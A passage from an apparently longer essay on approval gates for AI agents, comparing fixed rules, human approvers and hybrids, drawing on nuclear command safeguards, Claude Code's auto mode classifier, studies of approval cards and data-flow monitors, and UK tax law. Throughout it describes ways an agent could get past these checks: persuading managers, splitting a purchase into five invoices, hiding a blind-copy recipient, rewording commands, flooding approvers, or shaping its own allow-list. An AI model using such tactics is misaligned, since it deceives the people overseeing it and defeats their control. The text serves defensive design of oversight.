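Governments have been more concerned with keeping people in charge of their most serious decisions. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In November 2026, just after Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed more broadly that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed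 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The Chinese account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention a rule about military operations. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, pointed out that nobody had published any rules or a way to verify them. It also asked whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. A commander who approves only the operation is in the same position as the manager who approved "restock the warehouse".

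People who argue for a human approver usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers indicated an American missile launch in 1983. He believed, correctly, that it was a false alarm, and did not alert his superiors. A fixed rule that relied on the same computers would have passed the alarm on. Such a gate is meant to respond only to a real attack, but its inputs would have falsely indicated one.

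Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, doubts that most people in Petrov's position would do as well as he did, because people tend to trust automated systems. He cites a CNN report from September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from a false intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI. Military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered. People were making the decisions, so a requirement for human involvement would not have prevented the mistake. How the error was discovered isn't publicly known, so it's unclear whether human judgment also prevented the boarding. Keating also cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI system that selected bombing targets in Gaza, despite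 evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

A person who nearly always agrees with the machine still provides some protection. If an officer would go along with 90% of false alarms, requiring his consent prevents 10% of the wrong launches, as long as he never starts one himself. But that is much less protection than "human control" suggests, and it could disappear if engineers relied on him and tested the warning system less carefully. Keating's examples therefore support giving the officer better information and more time, not removing him. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that the broad principle of human launch authority must become a set of operational safeguards.

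### Conditions that favour each gate

When a single wrong approval does permanent harm, the chance of any failure is what matters. The manager and the rule are equally risky at

n = ln(1 − g) / ln(1 − h),

which is roughly g/h when both are small and 4.35 in the invented example. Designers often keep people for irreversible actions, but irreversibility favours a person only if bad requests will be few. If an agent can keep asking, it favours the rule. The company has some control over this number. If a manager's refusal is final for a month, the agent gets one attempt at persuading her instead of 50.

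When the company can undo or absorb a wrong approval, the average loss matters more, and the comparison is between hn and gr. Frequent requests favour the rule because they tire the manager and spread the work of writing the rule over more cases, but they can also increase the damage from a gap. If the bookkeeper checks the payments once a week, an agent that makes 50 bad requests a day can use the gap 250 times in a working week before she notices.

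The value of g depends largely on how well the gate's inputs measure the rule's purpose. It can be close to zero for a cap meant only to limit daily spending, but not for a rule that stands in for a manager's considered consent. Making the rule stricter can reduce g, but the model leaves out wrong refusals, so a fair comparison also has to include cases like the plumber, whose payment the manager would have approved and the rule would block.

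| Action | Can the company or country recover from one error? | How often do requests come? | Can fixed inputs measure the purpose? | Gate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for cartons, to limit daily spending | Yes | Daily | Yes | Rule |
| Buying a £48,000 machine | Yes, at a cost | A few times a year | No | Manager |
| Launching a nuclear weapon | No | Almost never | No | Human |
| Letting an agent erase live data | No | Often | Poorly | Neither alone |

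In the last case, an agent can ask many times, a single wrong deletion is permanent, and whether the data is still needed may depend on facts that no database records. A manager would eventually approve a wrong deletion, and a rule strict enough to be safe would block most of the legitimate ones. The company could use both a rule and a person at the same gate, or it could make deletions recoverable by keeping a tested daily backup that the agent can't reach. With the backup, a wrong deletion would destroy at most a day's work, and the company could then choose the gate with the lowest average loss.

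## Designs that combine fixed rules with human judgment

A company can use a hybrid gate, which combines a fixed rule with a manager's judgment, for actions that neither can guard well alone, such as erasing live data. How well the gate works depends mainly on which one prevails when the two conflict.

### Who can overrule whom

Let R again be the set of requests that the rule permits, and let H be the set that the manager would approve.

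If both must approve, the gate lets through only the requests in both sets, R ∩ H, so finding a gap in the rule or convincing the manager is not enough on its own. With the invented figures used earlier (a 5% error rate for the manager and a 20% chance of a gap in the rule), 50 bad requests would lead to 0.5 wrong approvals on average, compared with 2.5 for the manager alone and 10 for the rule alone. This assumes that her errors are independent of the rule's. Wrong refusals become more common, because either approver can stop a good request. Where the rule has a gap, only the manager can stop a bad request, so her tiredness matters as much there as it would without the rule.

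If the manager may grant exceptions, the gate lets through any request that either the rule or the manager allows (R ∪ H). She can approve the plumber's payment, which the rule blocks. But the agent can now try to persuade her to approve the requests that the rule was meant to stop. Nobody reviews what the rule allows, so its gap also remains. This hybrid keeps both weaknesses, and its main attraction is that it reduces wrong refusals, which are the errors staff complain about.

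A manager who may only refuse can block a payment that the rule allows but cannot release one that it forbids. If she always responds, this design lets through the same payments as one where both the rule and the manager must approve. If she doesn't respond, a payment that the rule allows goes out, whereas it would be stopped if her approval were required. Inattention is therefore the main weakness. Persuasion matters less, because an agent that wins her over gets only what the rule already allows.

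In another arrangement, people write the rule in advance and are absent when the gate applies it. The system from Millstone and colleagues mostly works this way. A data owner sets limits that nobody further down can widen. The owner's rules can also hold a request for a person to decide, and the request is refused if nobody answers in time. The external check reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, but it raised the share they completed both usefully and safely by 21.8 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 35.2). Millstone and colleagues did not test how well people decide the held requests. The written rules also left a gap that let an agent in one trial infer something about hidden records from the number of rows it got back.

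The last kind of hybrid delays each approved request so that somebody can take a second look. It fails if nobody looks in time. Suppose a bookkeeper reviews pending payments once a week and the delay is 48 hours. A payment requested at a random moment has a two in seven chance, about 29%, of being reviewed before it goes out. An eight-day delay would guarantee a review, but it would also make the cartons arrive more than a week late.

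The two errors from the payment gate show how the arrangements differ.

| Arrangement | £8,000 invoice that the rule wrongly allows | £60 plumber that the rule wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Stopped if the manager spots the problem | Refused |
| Manager may grant exceptions | Paid without review | Paid if the manager agrees |
| Manager may only refuse | Stopped if she objects in time | Refused |
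| Managers wrote the rule and are absent | Paid | Refused |
| Delay before payment | Stopped if somebody looks in time | Refused |

The plumber can be paid only if the manager can approve exceptions to the rules, but this also gives the agent a chance to talk her into paying £25,000 to a firm she has never heard of.

### Two approvers who miss the same things

Requiring two approvals helps most when the approvers make different mistakes. The study of 1,053 paid testers offers a way to check this, because Anthropic also ran its classifier, the trained model that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code, on the same dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them and missed 116. The testers blocked 143, but only six of those were among the 116 that the classifier missed. If every command had needed approval from both, the number of dangerous commands approved would have been

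116 − 6 = 110 of 1,053, or 10.4%.

If the two had erred independently, the share would have been

(116 / 1,053) × (910 / 1,053) = 9.5%,

where 910 is the number of commands that the testers approved. Independent testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught six, which suggests that the commands that fooled the classifier were also harder for people. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce if the cases were separate, but many testers may have seen the same command, in which case it is weaker evidence.

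The classifier alone approves 11.0% of dangerous commands, the testers alone approve 86.4%, and the two together approve 10.4%, so the testers add little to the classifier. Tired reviewers add even less. Over a long session, the testers' block rate falls from about 17% to 5%. Even if their errors were independent of the classifier's, this would raise the share approved by both from about 9.1% to 10.5%. Of every 180 dangerous commands, the person would by then be stopping about one that the classifier missed.

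The testers and the classifier also worked separately. Someone who knows that a model is checking the same commands may read them less carefully, so the pair could do worse than these figures suggest.

This calculation pairs people with a learned classifier rather than a fixed rule. A person and a classifier both judge what a command appears to do, so they unsurprisingly miss some of the same commands. A spending cap checks only a total. Its errors may overlap less with a manager's, so a manager might add more to a cap than the testers added to the classifier.

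### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the default way to run Anthropic's Claude Code, combines several of these arrangements. According to Anthropic's documentation, it handles actions in a fixed order. It first applies rules that the user or her employer has written. A "deny" rule blocks an action, an "allow" rule usually lets it through, and an "ask" rule refers it to the user. It then automatically approves most actions that only read files or that edit files in the project folder. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.

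Some of the users' own rules would defeat this order. For example, a rule that allows any Python program would let almost any action run without the classifier checking it. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that any list of these rules will "inevitably be incomplete".

Within the classifier, rules that Anthropic calls hard denies come first, and neither the user's wishes nor a written exception can override them. The built-in hard deny covers sending private data to an outside destination. Soft denies cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which can overwrite other people's changes in a shared code repository. A written exception or a specific instruction from the user can override a soft deny.

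Anthropic says that the classifier is designed never to approve actions in the hard-deny category. But a model has to judge whether an action fits a rule written in ordinary language, and it can make mistakes. In its configuration guide, Anthropic tells administrators who need an absolute bar to use a deny rule in their company's central settings, which the software applies before the classifier evaluates the action. Rules that match a command's text can miss a reworded command. According to the guide, an ask rule for commands that begin "git push" misses the same operation if the agent puts an option between the two words.

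The agent cannot argue with the classifier directly, because Anthropic removes the agent's messages before the classifier reads the session. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's tools, so that hostile text on a web page cannot reach the classifier that way. Anthropic reports that the classifier did worse on a test set when it could read this material. The classifier still reads mainly the user's messages, the agent's actions and a file of project instructions, so anyone who can edit that file can put text in front of the classifier.

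The user's consent is the step most open to persuasion. If the classifier blocks a force-push, the user can clear the block by telling Claude to go ahead. She has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code the agent may overwrite, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. This prevents some careless approvals, but the agent can still convince her that the force-push is necessary and tell her what to type, without any of that explanation reaching the classifier.

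The classifier can also wrongly infer that a user has consented to an action. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) is not a request for a force-push.

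The classifier in the same test works in two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. The second reviews only what the first has blocked, so it can only grant exceptions. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced wrong refusals from 8.5% to 0.4%. On the 52 dangerous actions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The dangerous sample is small and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, but one would expect the same trade-off from any gate that reviews only its refusals.

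After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This stops the agent from endlessly trying variations on the classifier. But it also hands the decision from a classifier that caught 89% of dangerous commands to a human, and human testers caught only 13.6%. The user has some advantages over those testers, since she has probably answered fewer prompts and can find out what the classifier blocked. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes. Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

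### Approving the exact effect

Human approval adds little to a hybrid design if the action approved differs from the action taken. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two conditions for an approval to protect anyone. An agent controlled by an attacker must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that takes place.

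They built a gate that works in five steps:

1. The agent sends its proposed action to a separate computer that it does not control.
2. That computer converts the action into a standard description and stores it.
3. The computer's own software uses the description to write an approval card, which lists every recipient, amount and other detail. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
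4. The user reads the card on her phone, which signs a fingerprint of the stored description.
5. The computer carries out the stored action once. If the agent sends a changed version after approval, the computer refuses it.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to her boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address but doesn't mention it when describing the email. The researchers showed the agent's description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved. When they showed the models the card, which listed both addresses, all 15 refused.

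Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% when they saw the agent's descriptions and 98% when they saw the cards. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the cards and none with the descriptions. Most of those refusals happened because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

Tying the approval to the stored action stopped attacks that changed the action's details after the user had approved it. These attacks succeeded every time when approvals were tied only to a session, and never with the new gate. The researchers also examined software that developers use to run agents, and could test for this protection in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, someone could change the action between approval and execution.

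The card helps only if the approver relies on it. In a larger set of simulated attacks, the agent described a harmless action while requesting a harmful one. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an approver who saw only the agent's description, and 3% of the time against one who compared the card with the task. They still succeeded 54% of the time if the approver saw the card but believed the agent's explanation in the untrusted box. Removing the box reduced the success rate to 5%.

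The approvers in these experiments were language models or simple programs with assumed error rates, not people, so the results show what a good card makes possible but not how often a busy manager would benefit. With these simulated approvers, the gate allowed all 97 legitimate tasks to be completed. Attacks that flooded the approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on how many the agent could send. The gate also let users tick a box to allow similar actions in future. With a careless simulated approver, that option raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because a single bad approval then covered later requests.

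The 3% of attacks that got past the careful approver used actions that the gate's rules allowed without human approval. Even if the gate required approval for the five invoices, a manager could approve them all without noticing that together they paid for one machine, because each card would correctly show £9,600 going to a listed manufacturer.

### Adding up the earlier steps

Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor for requests that each look acceptable on their own. It records which files the agent reads, copies, combines and shares. When the agent creates a file, the monitor links it to everything the agent used to make it. A file made from raw invoice rows therefore stays linked to those rows, whether the agent names it report.csv or anything else.

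Before an important action, the monitor works out the action's overall effect and compares it with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation", or, if part of the record is missing, "unknown". When the researchers used it as an automatic gate, it blocked both violations and unknowns.

They tested the gate with two small language models as agents, each in 120 runs that contained an attack and 120 that did not.

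| Agent | Unsafe effects without the gate | Unsafe effects with the gate | Legitimate tasks completed without the gate | Legitimate tasks completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 104 of 120 (86.7%) | 100 of 120 (83.3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 106 of 120 (88.3%) |

The gate prevented most of the harm without human approval, but each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks. That loss would be larger relative to the harm prevented if attacks were rare. If 10 tasks in 1,000 contained an attack, the gate would prevent about four unsafe effects and stop about 33 legitimate tasks, at the first agent's rates.

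The monitor caught many violations only because it kept a record of earlier steps. In a separate test of 80 violations that depended on several steps, the full monitor caught 69, compared with 48 without the links between files and 16 without any accumulated record. When it did not compare actions with the user's own restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

The monitor depends on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of it, the first agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks, because the gate blocked whatever it could not trace. Attacks adapted to get past the monitor raised the unsafe effects from 6 to 12 in 120. The agents were also far less capable than today's leading models, which might find ways past the monitor that these attacks did not use.

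Hossain and colleagues suggest a better use for the human reviewer. The gate would decide the clear cases and send her only the unknowns, with a statement of what was missing from the record. She would get fewer prompts and might approve some of the legitimate tasks that the gate now blocks. They haven't tested this. It would also create a new weakness, since an agent that could make its record incomplete could choose which requests reached her.

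At the payment gate, a similar monitor could link the five invoices to the refused request for £48,000 and stop the second payment. The company would first have to make sure its records connected each invoice to the machine it covered.

### Coded locks and pairs of officers

The armed forces had to combine mechanical checks with human judgment long before AI agents existed. A nuclear weapon must work whenever the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". A wrong refusal could leave a country unable to retaliate, and a wrong approval could start a nuclear war.

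One American safeguard is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. The people guarding a weapon don't have the code, so a thief or rogue officer can't use the weapon just by getting hold of it. The lock can't be persuaded because it checks only the code.

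The other safeguard is the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes, and each person present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Together, the locks and the two-person rule require everyone involved to approve.

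The officers check that an order is genuine and then carry it out, without judging whether a war is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this work, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so these safeguards protect against a rogue officer but not against a president who has been misled.

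The locks slow a response and might prevent one entirely, because a locked weapon is useless if an attack kills the people who hold the codes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that commanders were so worried about delay that they kept the missiles' codes set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people in charge of the lock defeated it to avoid delay, which is also why developers turn off permission prompts.

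Britain accepts a different risk by letting its missile submarines fire without a code from shore, because an attack might cut them off. As a safeguard, several officers on board must cooperate to fire. Each new prime minister also writes sealed letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Once the prime minister is dead, nobody can persuade her to change the instructions, but they also can't reflect anything that happened after she wrote them.

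### A reasonableness test over detailed tax rules

British tax law has the problem of the five invoices on a much larger scale. It contains thousands of pages of detailed rules, and advisers are paid well to find arrangements that satisfy the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. In the Finance Act 2013, Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule that applies on top of the detailed ones.

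The rule covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". "Reasonable" is deliberately used twice, so the court asks whether anyone could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable, even if the court itself would not. If so, the taxpayer keeps the advantage. Under the Act, the court must consider whether the result fits the policy behind the detailed rules, whether the arrangement involves contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it is intended to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Splitting a £48,000 bill into five to avoid a limit would be a fair example of the last two.

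Before tax officials can apply the rule, they must ask for an opinion from an advisory panel of people from outside the tax authority. The opinion isn't binding, but a court has to take it into account, and the tax authority has to prove that the arrangement is abusive. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel considered a scheme that rewarded a company's employees in gold bullion and concluded that it was not a reasonable course of action.

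In this hybrid, people can override the detailed rules only to refuse something. The anti-abuse rule can take away a tax advantage but cannot grant one that the detailed rules deny. A taxpayer who persuades the panel and the court therefore gets only what the detailed rules already gave him.

This design gives taxpayers less certainty, because someone who has followed every detailed rule can still lose, and the tax authority offers no formal procedure for clearing a transaction under the anti-abuse rule in advance. The double test keeps that uncertainty away from ordinary tax planning, but it also lets through schemes that most people would dislike and some could reasonably defend.

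The rule is also slow, since a case can take years to go through an investigation, the panel and the courts. A manager could apply the same test at the payment gate and stop any payment that nobody could reasonably call an ordinary purchase, but she would have to decide much faster.

### Who may change the rule

In each of these hybrids, somebody can change the rule, and a requester that the gate blocks has reason to approach that person. With auto mode, a company's administrators can set deny rules that developers cannot remove. According to Anthropic's guide, the company can also set weaker blocks, called soft denies, which a developer can override by adding a personal exception. The classifier ignores exceptions in a project's own settings files, because otherwise a project downloaded from somebody else could grant itself permissions.

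After auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code may offer to draft a list of destinations for the classifier to trust, based partly on the hosts that Claude's commands have used in recent sessions. The developer must accept or reject the whole draft, although she can edit it later. An agent's past behaviour can therefore shape the rule that governs its future requests, and the developer is asked to approve that rule just after the gate has interrupted her work.

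The company can protect its £10,000 limit with a second gate, for example by requiring two directors to agree to any change, in addition to the 48-hour delay. But somebody can also change that requirement, and a third gate would have the same problem. The company can still choose who has the final say. A director who reviews the limit twice a year and never deals with the purchasing agent is harder for the agent to influence than a manager whose order has been blocked. However, the director may rely on a report from that manager, and the report's main argument may have come from the agent. Before the company relies on any hybrid, it has to ask who is allowed to change the rule and whether that person can be persuaded.
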